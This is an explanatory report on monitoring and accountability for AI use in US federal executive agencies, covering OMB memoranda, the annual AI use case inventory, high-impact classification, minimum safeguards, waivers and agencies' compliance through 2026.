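# Monitoring and Accountability for AI Use across Executive Branch Agencies

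## Agencies, overseers and what has to be monitored

The executive branch of the United States government carries out the laws. Its agencies pay pensions, collect taxes, screen travelers and run hospitals for veterans, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to do so. They listed 3,611 separate uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Monitoring and accountability for AI use are the ways a government keeps track of these systems and decides who is responsible when one harms somebody or an official misuses it. In the United States they consist of a yearly public inventory of AI uses, extra rules for the riskier ones, an AI official in each agency, and oversight by the auditors, legislators and judges who already monitored the executive branch before it used AI.

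### The executive branch and its overseers

Fifteen departments, such as the Treasury and Homeland Security, do much of the executive branch's work. Their programs are run by bureaus, such as the Internal Revenue Service in the Treasury. Independent agencies are outside the departments. Some, like the Social Security Administration, have a single head and work much as a department does. Others are regulatory commissions, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members Congress meant to protect from being dismissed by the president at will. Supporters of the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, dispute that protection.

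The current AI rules apply to nearly all of these bodies. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and sets management rules for agencies. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), uses a statutory definition of "agency" that covers departments, government corporations, independent regulatory agencies and the president's own executive office. It excludes the Federal Election Commission and government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories for national defense research.

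Several overseers can demand information from an agency, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Overseer | What it can demand | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| President | Written reports from department heads; changes of policy by executive order | Limited time and staff, set against about two million civilian employees |
| OMB | Inventories, plans and data; changes to an agency's budget request | Sees mostly what agencies submit |
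| Agency head | Any record or explanation from the agency's staff; from vendors, whatever the contract allows | Hears of most systems through layers of subordinates |
| Inspector general, who audits one agency from inside it | That agency's records; documents from contractors, by subpoena | Can recommend, but cannot order a system off |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress | Records of nearly any agency | Can only recommend |
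| Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if need be; it can also change the law or withhold money | Presidents may claim executive privilege; the majority party largely decides whom to summon |
| Courts | The record behind a decision and a lawful reason for it; they can strike the decision down | Act only when somebody with a real injury sues |

Agencies' use of AI is subject to ample formal oversight. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025, and ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing or advising on AI. The review also showed the limits of GAO's own influence. Officials at OMB, which writes most of the rules, declined to meet the auditors. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations that GAO made to 19 of them in December 2023.

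When the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026, it kept the office of its inspector general, which audits the department, outside the directive's scope, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. This helps keep the auditors free of the department's control, but it also means the department's AI rules do not cover any AI the auditors use.

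Courts are the overseers that an injured person can approach directly, but M-25-21 gives that person little basis for a claim. OMB wrote that the memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. Someone hurt by a badly tested model would therefore probably have to rely on another law, such as the one governing the benefit in question, and could not win simply by showing that the agency skipped a test OMB had asked for.

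### What an overseer may want to know

An overseer may want to know whether an agency uses a certain model for a certain job, which a list of systems can show. It may also want to know how a system affects people, for example how often a model wrongly flags an honest applicant. A list is nearly useless for this, so the overseer needs test results, records of decisions and some way to learn what happened to the applicants afterwards. Or it may want to know who is answerable for the system, meaning who approved it, who can switch it off and who has to explain a failure. Those facts are in contracts and in the orders by which officials delegate authority, not in performance data.

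Monitoring means continually collecting and reviewing information about what agencies and their systems do. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A government can monitor its agencies extensively with very little accountability.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that scores applications for disability payments by their risk of fraud. Applications that score above 80 out of 100 go to manual review, which takes two months. The agency monitors the model very well. It lists the model in its inventory and stores every score. After half a year, an analyst reports from the data that reviewers clear nine in ten of the flagged applicants, and that people who have recently moved house are flagged at three times the usual rate.

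Then one of those applicants, now two months behind on her rent, asks why her payment is late. Her caseworker did not choose the threshold of 80. The program manager kept the vendor's default, and the vendor met its contract by delivering scores. The agency's AI official read the analyst's report and filed it because nobody was responsible for acting on it. The agency has a full record of the harm, but no one has to justify the threshold to someone who can change it, release her payment or take the model out of service.

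Agencies must report what safeguards they have for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of agencies' AI inventories, found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025. This doesn't prove that the safeguards themselves were missing, but the systems were running while OMB and the public could see the gaps in reporting.

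An agency can also name an official to answer for a system but keep no record of the system's errors. The official then answers only for errors that a journalist or plaintiff happens to uncover.

### Why overseers know less than the people they oversee

Economists and political scientists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. A superior (the "principal") delegates work to a subordinate (the "agent" in this technical sense) who knows more about the work and may have different aims. A better-informed subordinate who shares the superior's aims will mostly do what the superior would have wanted, and one who has different aims but no private knowledge is easy to catch. A subordinate with both private knowledge and different aims can depart from the superior's wishes or slant the reports, and the superior may never find out.

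This can happen even when everyone is honest. In the disability case, the agency head may care most about wrongful delays, the program manager about clearing a backlog, and the vendor about renewing its contract. Congress delegates work to an agency, the agency head to a bureau, the bureau to a program office, and the program office often to a company, and some of the original intent is lost at each step.

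AI adds a gap at the far end of this chain, because the agency that uses a model may not know how it works. OMB allowed for this in its rules on testing before deployment. An agency without access to the source code, the model or the data may test by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results. In the second case, the agency and everyone above it depend on the vendor for evidence about the vendor's own product.

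Scholars have long disagreed about how much this matters in general. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one group that assumed expert bureaucrats would systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating meant abdicating, and another that pointed to the amount of oversight and assumed it was enough. Both groups made assumptions about what an overseer learns, which depends a good deal on how the overseer looks for information.

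### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do on its own initiative, by reading reports, holding routine hearings and sending out auditors. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, object to them and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself. Congress does little inspecting of its own under this second approach and steps in when someone complains.

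McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the many scholars who then accused Congress of neglecting oversight had looked only for patrols. A legislator on patrol spends much of the time examining conduct that bothers no voter, and misses some conduct that does, because a patrol covers only a sample. Alarms direct the legislator to conduct that somebody objects to. The legislator gets the credit for fixing the problem, while the people who complain, and the agencies and courts that hear them, bear much of the cost. A legislator with limited time would sensibly prefer alarms.

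Later work suggests that Congress patrols more than this account implies. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) pointed to research finding that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) concluded from an exploratory analysis of new data that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on agencies even though Congress is poorly designed for the task. These findings are about oversight in general and may not carry over to AI.

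Patrols are expensive, and they cost more as the number of systems grows. They can also miss problems. An inspector who works from a list of AI systems will not find those left off it, an agency that expects a visit can tidy up beforehand, and a vendor may change its software the week after the inspector leaves.

A worse problem with using alarms to monitor AI is that someone has to raise them. Hall and Miler (2008), summarizing the 1984 argument, wrote that disaffected interests will "invariably" do so. That is plausible for a trade association that dislikes a new regulation, but much less so for a disability applicant who knows that her payment is late but not that a model put her in the queue. Even when people do raise alarms, they do so after the harm, and the system favors those with lawyers and organizations behind them.

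Oversight of AI that relies on complaints (the "fire alarm") therefore depends on some earlier routine inspection (the "patrol"). A public inventory is mainly a form of inspection, since OMB collects it on a schedule without waiting for complaints. It can also help a reporter or a legal aid lawyer connect a series of odd decisions to a particular system, though notifying the people affected would do this more directly. Without an inventory or notices, a government that waits for complaints will tend to hear about errors that are easy to see, such as a chatbot's wrong answer, and miss a skewed score that applicants never learn about.

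### The laws and memoranda

The present rules took shape between December 2020 and April 2025, through two statutes, an executive order and two OMB memoranda. President Trump signed the order, Executive Order 13960, near the end of his first term. It set common principles for agencies' use of AI and started the inventory, but its definition of an agency excluded the independent regulatory agencies. Any later president can revoke it.

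The AI in Government Act followed in the same month, as part of a spending law. It created an AI Center of Excellence in the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for other agencies, and required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. GAO reported in December 2023, three years later, that OMB had still not issued the guidance, so agencies could not draw up the plans for complying with it that the Act required.

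In December 2022 the Advancing American AI Act put the inventory into statute. The text, which stands as a note in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, obliges OMB to make each agency head keep a list of current and planned AI uses and publish it as far as is practicable. The duty has limits:

- It runs for only five years, so it will lapse around the beginning of 2028 unless Congress renews it.
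- It does not apply to the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies.
- The Act's definition of an AI system excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or map navigation. That was probably a small exception in 2022, and it has grown as vendors have built AI assistants into ordinary office software.

OMB's first memorandum under this framework, M-24-10, came out in March 2024, five months after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. It gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to either put safeguards on AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. But agencies had identified 227 such uses by mid-December, and 206 of them had received extensions of up to a year, according to the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024).

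President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and called for new memoranda, and on April 3 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The policy changed less than the politics might suggest. The new memorandum pushes agencies harder to adopt AI and has a single high-impact category, but it keeps the inventory, the safeguards for risky uses and the Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for all of this in each agency. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reached much the same conclusion. Separate policies, not M-25-21, govern AI that forms part of a national security system. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported on a June 2026 presidential directive that presses those agencies for speed and calls for closer partnerships with AI companies.

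Nothing appears to have replaced M-25-21 as of early October 2026. OMB's list of its memoranda, complete to June 24, 2026, contains no successor. It does include *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which adds contract terms for buying language models and expires after two years. Agencies also still use the high-impact category. In August the Office of Personnel Management advised that some uses of AI in evaluating job applicants probably fall outside the group that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the September Homeland Security directive refers to M-25-21 for its definition of high-impact AI.

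On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. Agencies do not have to reissue older documents, and the new term covers the same systems for now, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). But the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a statutory definition, and a broader or narrower definition could change which systems agencies have to report.

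H.R. 8516, an April 2026 bill before Congress titled *To make certain improvements relating to artificial intelligence, and for other purposes*, would make a more substantial change. The draft text (U.S. House, 2026) has sections on agency AI officers, a council for them and reports by GAO. Chief AI Officers currently get their government-wide mandate from M-25-21, which OMB could withdraw without asking Congress.

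## How the annual federal AI inventory is compiled

Once a year, each civilian agency identifies how its offices use AI, reports those uses to OMB and posts most of them on its website. OMB then combines the posted lists into one public file. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which sets the rules for the latest round, defines an AI use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. Each entry therefore describes one use of AI, so an agency that uses the same language model to sort complaints and to translate forms may need to write two entries.

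For example, suppose caseworkers in the office that uses the disability agency's fraud-scoring model also draft letters with a commercial AI assistant. The two tools would appear in different parts of the inventory.

### From the program office to the Chief AI Officer

A scoring model will not reach the inventory unless the program manager who buys it recognizes it as AI. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) quotes the broad statutory definition in full and adds that no system is too simple to qualify, but that software following only human-written rules does not. A product that flags everyone who moved twice in a year because a programmer wrote that rule is therefore not AI for the inventory, while one that learned from past cases to give such people higher scores is. A manager who bought a "claims management suite" may not know which kind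 she has. OMB tells agencies to count AI that is embedded in a larger product and to report a use when they are unsure.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions and deadlines, but each agency decides how to collect answers from its bureaus. An agency might send every bureau a spreadsheet, search its purchasing records or ask the staff who approve new software. AI uses are left out when nobody asks the right office. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 but published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Its inspector general later found that the inventory omitted a fraud-detection pilot and told the SBA to create a process for collecting all its uses, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reported.

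The Chief AI Officer answers for the agency's list as a whole, and that officer's staff have to apply OMB's exclusions:

- The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies submit no inventory.
- Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system.
- Agencies leave out AI used for basic or applied research. They must still list it if the research is meant to produce a particular application for the agency, if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved its move into operations.

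The research exclusion gives agencies the most room for judgment, because a laboratory can often describe the same project as either applied research or application development. The scoring model doesn't fall under any of the exclusions, so the agency has to report it.

### Individual entries and the consolidated form

Agencies can report common commercial tools in bulk. OMB considered it impracticable to require an entry for every use of off-the-shelf software, but concluded that the law did not allow agencies to omit these uses entirely. Its consolidated form therefore lists 20 everyday tasks, and an agency answers once for each task, even if many offices use AI for it. Most of the tasks are office work, such as transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents and writing code. The form also covers managing cybersecurity controls, booking travel and unlocking a phone by facial recognition.

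OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) is a completed form from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that hears disputes over workplace safety citations. The commission answered yes for five of the 20 tasks. For each of the five, it named a product, such as Microsoft Defender or SAP Concur, and reported a range of 1–100 licenses or users.

The caseworkers' letters would go on this form under drafting documents. The form would show which assistant the agency uses and roughly how many people have it, but not that caseworkers use it to write to people whose payments are late. The scoring model needs its own entry because scoring applicants for fraud is not among the 20 tasks. An agency must also write an individual entry for any high-impact use, even if the tool is a standard commercial product.

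The government-wide total counts only individual entries, as Felt and Pan (2026) explain in *Governance of AI*. The U.S. International Trade Commission adds nothing to that total because its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists 11 everyday tasks, nine of them done with Microsoft 365 Copilot, and no individual entries. Yet Government Executive found a version of Copilot in 102 individual entries across the government. Some of these are presumably specialized uses outside the 20 everyday tasks, but others may be uses that a different agency would have reported on the form as everyday tasks.

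An agency can give a chatbot to 50,000 employees for everyday tasks without adding an entry to the inventory's total. This matters because chatbots are spreading quickly. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites OMB's deputy director for management as saying that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported deploying at least one major chatbot in 2025.

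### What an individual entry contains

OMB's 2025 list has 23 fields that can apply to any individual entry, though agencies do not have to complete all of them for every use. For the scoring model, the main ones might look like this:

| What OMB asks for | What the disability agency might enter |
|---|---|
| Name, bureau and topic area | Fraud risk score; disability claims bureau; benefits processing |
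| Problem, expected benefits and outputs | Reviewers can't check every application; earlier detection of fraud; a score from 0 to 100 |
| Stage and starting date | Deployed; March 2025 |
| Type of AI | Machine learning |
| Bought or built | Bought, with the vendor's name |
| Security authorization to operate | Yes, with the name of the system |
| Data used to train or evaluate the model | Five years of past applications |
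| Personal information | Yes, with a link to the privacy impact assessment |
| Demographic variables in the model | Age |
| High-impact? | Yes |
| Withhold from the public? | No |

The inventory has no field for the threshold of 80, the two-month wait or the number of honest applicants the model flags, though the agency could include these facts in a free-text answer. Nine more fields apply to high-impact uses in full operation, but most of them record whether a safeguard such as testing or an appeal process exists, and none records test results.

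OMB also removed some questions it had asked for 2024. One was for the contract's identification number, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. Agencies now name the vendor instead, so the public can see who supplied a tool but will find it harder to locate the particular purchase.

Each entry has one of four stages. In "pre-deployment," the agency is still developing or acquiring the tool, and in "pilot," it is running a limited test. A "deployed" use is one the agency has authorized or is actively using. A "retired" use was in the previous year's inventory but has since ended. The agency reports it as retired once and can then delete it. An office that adopts a tool in February and abandons it in October apparently never has to list it, because no earlier inventory included it and none of the other three stages applies.

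### From OMB to the public file

For the 2025 round, agencies had to submit their entries and the consolidated form to OMB by December 22, 2025. OMB committed to working with them to check the submissions against its required fields. This check can catch blank answers, but it is unlikely to catch a use of AI that an agency leaves out entirely. The guidance does not describe any comparison of the entries with contracts or with the software on agencies' networks.

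Each agency then had until January 28, 2026 to post its list online. An agency can withhold a use from the public list if the law or a government-wide policy protects it from disclosure, for example under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, but OMB still receives the entry. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It may not withhold a use to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment, or because the public never deals with the tool directly.

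The public can do little to check whether agencies follow these rules. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' independent recount of OMB's data, reports 24 entries marked as withheld in OMB's file, 15 of them from NASA. The file does not show uses that agencies removed completely. For 2024, OMB told agencies, including the Defense Department, to publish aggregate figures on uses they could not list. The 2025 guidance does not require this.

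Internal lists can be much longer than public ones. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). AI Analytics counts 129 in the public file for the whole Treasury Department, including the IRS. Withheld uses, research projects, tasks moved to the consolidated form, and a different way of counting might each explain part of the difference.

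In the last step, OMB merges the agencies' lists. In FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, described OMB as compiling "publicly posted" submissions for release on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agency that posts late can therefore miss the first version of the merged list. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency released its list on February 10, nearly two weeks after the deadline, and revised it in April and May.

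The merged file also goes out of date. Government Executive reported that the file was last updated on April 14, 2026. The Department of Homeland Security posted a revised inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The agency's own page is a better source for the current status of an AI use.

### The totals, and why they differ

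| Inventory | Individual entries | Agencies with entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024, on December 17, 2024 | 1,757 | 37 |
| 2024, after late submissions | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 |

The count of 1,757 AI use cases for 2024 was correct when OMB published it, two days after the deadline. An archived copy of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) lists the 37 agencies that had reported by then. The Departments of Justice, Transportation and Education are not among them. OMB said it would process updates on a rolling basis, and the count later reached 2,133.

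Some reports still use the early count of 1,757. Government Executive compared it with the 3,611 entries for 2025 and calculated growth of 105%. Growth from the later count was 69%, the figure Brookings gives. The number of entries that agencies labeled as affecting rights or safety also rose, from 227 in December 2024 to 351 in the later data.

Sources differ on the number of agencies for 2025. Brookings, AI Analytics, and Felt and Pan all give 41, while Government Executive reported 56 without explaining the number. The larger count may include agencies that, like the trade commission, filed only the consolidated form. Both numbers would then be right, but this is a guess.

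The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had the most entries in 2025, with 447. NASA followed with 425, Veterans Affairs with 367, Energy with 340 and Justice with 314. These five agencies account for 52% of the total.

### How much of the growth is real

The inventory grew by 1,478 entries between the final 2024 count and the 2025 count. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, an increase equal to about 28% of the government's net growth. NASA attributed most of its increase to more comprehensive reporting, which included research and development uses it had previously left out. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or use of AI.

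A change in OMB's wording helps explain this. For 2024, OMB excluded research and development, which it defined to include devising new applications. For 2025, it excluded only basic and applied research and told agencies to list projects intended to produce a particular application for their own use. A hypothetical NASA team building a model to sort satellite images for the agency's analysts could probably have left the project out in 2024 but would have had to list it in 2025, even if the project had not changed.

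Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth in entries from 69% to 51%. Also excluding the Department of Energy, which reported a 330% increase (roughly 260 more entries), lowers it to about 40%. Energy's count also jumped in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research and development, and then fell the next year. That history is a reason for caution about the latest rise, though some of it may well be new use.

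The remaining 40% does not reliably measure growth in AI use either, because the set of reporting agencies changed. Brookings found that nine agencies reported for the first time in 2025. Since the total was 41 in both years, at least nine agencies that reported in 2024 must be absent from the 2025 file. Asked whether the increase came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the data at Brookings, told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." This seems the fairest reading. Agencies are very likely using more AI, but the inventory cannot show how much more.

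The total includes AI projects at every stage from planning to retirement, so it can rise even if no more systems are in operation. In AI Analytics' recount, agencies marked 1,040 entries as deployed, or 29% of the total. Another 1,479 were in pre-deployment, 440 were pilots, 314 were retired, and 338 had no stage given.

Entries also vary widely in importance. HHS cautioned that the use cases in its 2024 inventory "come in various sizes." A tool that helps six scientists label images is one entry, and so is a model that scores every application for disability payments. The form has no field for how many people a use affects, how many decisions it informs or what it costs. The total number of entries therefore does not show how much the government relies on AI or how much harm a failure could do.

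The inventories are incomplete even for agencies that report. Brookings notes that they do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative the Trump administration launched in 2025.

The inventory is more useful for looking up particular uses than for measuring federal AI use overall. A researcher can see that an agency has acknowledged a tool, who supplied it and what it is supposed to do, and can check whether the entry changes the next year. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Identification numbers would make matching much easier. Agencies assign them and send them to OMB, but OMB lets agencies remove them from the public version, so outsiders often can't follow an entry through a change of name as OMB can.

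### The 2026 inventory and AI agents

As of early October 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory, though agencies may have them. OMB circulated its first 2025 instructions, dated June 27, within the government without publishing them, and the public learned of them because FedScoop obtained a copy.

For the 2024 inventory, OMB issued its guidance in August and collected the inventories in mid-December. For 2025, it first set deadlines of November 4 for submission and December 2 for publication, then moved them to December 22 and January 28 because of a 43-day government shutdown. On a similar schedule, agencies would post their 2026 inventories on their websites around the turn of the year. Few rounds remain before the statutory duty lapses, though OMB could continue the inventory under its own rules.

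It is also unclear how the next round will treat AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Agents already count as AI because the statutory definition includes "an intelligent software agent." But the 2025 inventory has no field specifically for whether a use involves an agent, which tools the agent can operate, or what it may do without approval. The field for the type of AI is multiple choice, and the guidance does not list the choices. For 2024, OMB asked whether a tool that affected rights or safety could act without direct human involvement in ways that had a significant impact, but it dropped that question for 2025.

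The consolidated form could make AI agents even harder to identify. The 20 everyday tasks include booking travel, generating code and managing security controls, all of which an agency might give to an AI agent. If the use is not high-impact, the agency can report a product that suggests a hotel and one that books and pays for it with the same "yes." An official could not learn from the 2025 forms how many AI agents can spend money or change records on an agency's behalf, and would have to ask each agency directly.

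## How high-impact uses are identified and controlled

Agencies decide for themselves whether their AI uses are high-impact, and they do not need OMB's approval for the classification. The disability agency answered yes to "High-impact?" in its inventory entry for the fraud-scoring model. If the agency had answered no, it could have run the same model without any of the safeguards, such as testing and appeals, that M-25-21 requires only for high-impact AI.

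### The "principal basis" test

Under OMB's definition, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
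- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

Officials can usually tell whether a decision affects one of these interests. It is harder to tell whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, and OMB does not define that phrase. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis. OMB wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the agency's decision.

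OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and controlling the movement of vehicles that could injure people. The category for public benefits covers deciding who is eligible and detecting attempted fraud, so the scoring model falls within it. A use outside the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition.

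The wording of the list is partly circular. OMB presumes a use in these categories to be high-impact where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, but the presumption should help settle whether it does. An official who thinks a tool merely assists staff can argue that the presumption never applied, so no rebuttal is needed. Brookings describes the Biden administration's rules as covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is a wider test, though FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* notes that the older definitions also depended on whether AI was "a principal basis."

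### From a description to a signature

The procedure has roughly five steps:

1. The program office describes what the AI produces and what staff do with it.
2. It compares that description with the definition and the 15 categories.
3. If the use is in a listed category but an official believes it does not meet the definition, that official documents the reasons and notifies the Chief AI Officer. The official does not need the Chief AI Officer's agreement, but the Chief AI Officer can reclassify the use at any time and must give OMB the determination on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification.
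4. If the use is high-impact, the agency carries out the minimum practices. An employee who did not help develop the tool reviews the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk.
5. Once the tool is running, the agency monitors it. If the tool falls short of the minimum practices, the agency needs a waiver or has to stop using it.

Suppose the disability agency's program manager writes that the model "scores every application for fraud risk and sends those above 80 to a manual review lasting two months." The score is the only reason for the decision to hold an application, and a two-month delay in disability payments is a material effect, so the model is high-impact.

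Suppose she writes instead that the model "helps reviewers decide which applications need a closer look, and a reviewer makes every decision to approve or deny." This is true of the same software. But because it leaves out the delay, the decision at issue becomes the final approval or denial, which a reviewer makes from the applicant's file, and the score looks like a way of organizing the work. She can then notify the Chief AI Officer that the output is not a principal basis for the decision, and the agency does not have to apply any of the safeguards.

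The refugee office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children it has released from its care. FedScoop found that a 2024 inventory entry called "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions," which fell under the stricter rules, described a tool that would recommend which forms to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry, titled "Structuring Notice of Concern Data," describes extracting facts from the forms and checking that they are complete. It does not mention priorities and is labeled "not high-impact." The new label may well be right if HHS removed the ranking function, but the inventory does not show whether it did. If HHS changed only the description, children's cases may still depend on a ranking that nobody has to test.

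### The minimum practices

M-25-21 requires seven practices for high-impact AI. The last column of the table below lists evidence that an auditor could reasonably ask the disability agency for, though OMB does not prescribe it.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Evidence for the scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test for the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce risks | A dated report on how often the model flags honest applicants, using cases the vendor did not train it on |
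| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects, costs and schedule for reassessment | The signed assessment, with the independent reviewer's comments |
| Monitoring for adverse effects | Test and review the tool periodically, and correct problems | Error rates over time, and a record of what the agency changed |
| Operator training | Train and assess staff on the particular system | Attendance records, and tests of whether reviewers know what a score of 80 means |
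| Human oversight and fail-safes | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a way to limit serious harm | The name of an official who can switch off the score, and a trial showing that payments continue without it |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Numbers of appeals, waiting times and outcomes |
| User feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say | The comments, and the decisions they influenced |

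The impact assessment takes the most work. The agency must compare the AI's expected benefits with its existing process and summarize the data behind the model, including any information about groups protected by discrimination law. It must also describe how using the AI, or not using it, could affect privacy and civil rights. The independent reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, but the reviewer has no veto. OMB encourages agencies to have someone accountable for the program's results give the final approval. At the disability agency, this could be the program manager, who wants to clear a backlog.

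M-25-21 requires agencies both to collect monitoring data and to mitigate the problems they find. The disability agency's AI official read the analyst's report but did not mitigate the problems it identified.

None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell applicants that it used a model to score them, so applicants may have a right to human review but not know they have a reason to request it. Agencies can also decide that an appeal is not appropriate. FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security listed an appeal process as "not applicable" for Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool that the department classifies as high-impact.

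Intelligence agencies are exempt from all of these requirements. The Defense Department must follow them except for its national security systems, but it files no inventory, so the public cannot look up how it classifies its uses.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A small pilot does not have to meet the minimum practices in full, but the agency must still apply them where practicable. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot, the agency must limit its scale and duration, and people should be able to opt out where possible. OMB does not say how small or short a pilot has to be, so an agency could keep a working system in pilot status for a long time.

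A waiver excuses a particular use from one or more practices. To grant one, the Chief AI Officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's essential work. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must renew it every year. Under OMB's reporting guidance, the officer must report a new or revoked waiver within 30 days. The guidance also set April 3, 2026 as the date for agencies to publish a summary of each waiver. For secret uses, an agency publishes only the number of waivers.

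Few waivers are publicly known. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on an inquiry to 28 agencies, describes one in use at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The waiver excuses a document search tool from independent review, but the department classifies that tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. Most agencies did not mention waivers, although M-25-21 requires agencies that have none to say so publicly.

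Agencies may have little need for waivers when they can avoid the same duties by reclassifying a use or calling it a pilot. A waiver requires a senior official's personal decision and annual renewal, while a determination that a use is not high-impact requires a notice from a less senior official.

Homeland Security's revised AI directive lets its Chief AI Officer waive the department's own AI rules, including its list of prohibited uses, but not the law or government-wide policy, MeriTalk reported. The officer must therefore still meet OMB's conditions to waive one of the seven practices.

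An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that does not comply, unless it is covered by a waiver or a valid pilot. This duty applies only to the AI function, so the disability agency could switch off the fraud score and keep processing claims in the same software.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

OMB gave agencies a year to put the practices in place. FedScoop's inquiry that April found a mixture of compliance, relabeling and silence.

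The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which had the most work to do, filled in the nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or returned them to the pre-deployment stage, where the requirement does not yet apply. The Labor Department also reported full compliance and said it had paused or discontinued any tools that fell short, but it did not name them. Its updated inventory listed one high-impact use, software that removes personal information from documents.

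Some agencies' claims of compliance did not match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory entry showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot and kept two other high-impact uses, neither of which had any information about appeals. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to terminate anything, but its inventory did not classify uses by risk.

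The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Energy Department removed it from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The EPA was still working on its one deployed high-impact use. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates and did not respond to FedScoop.

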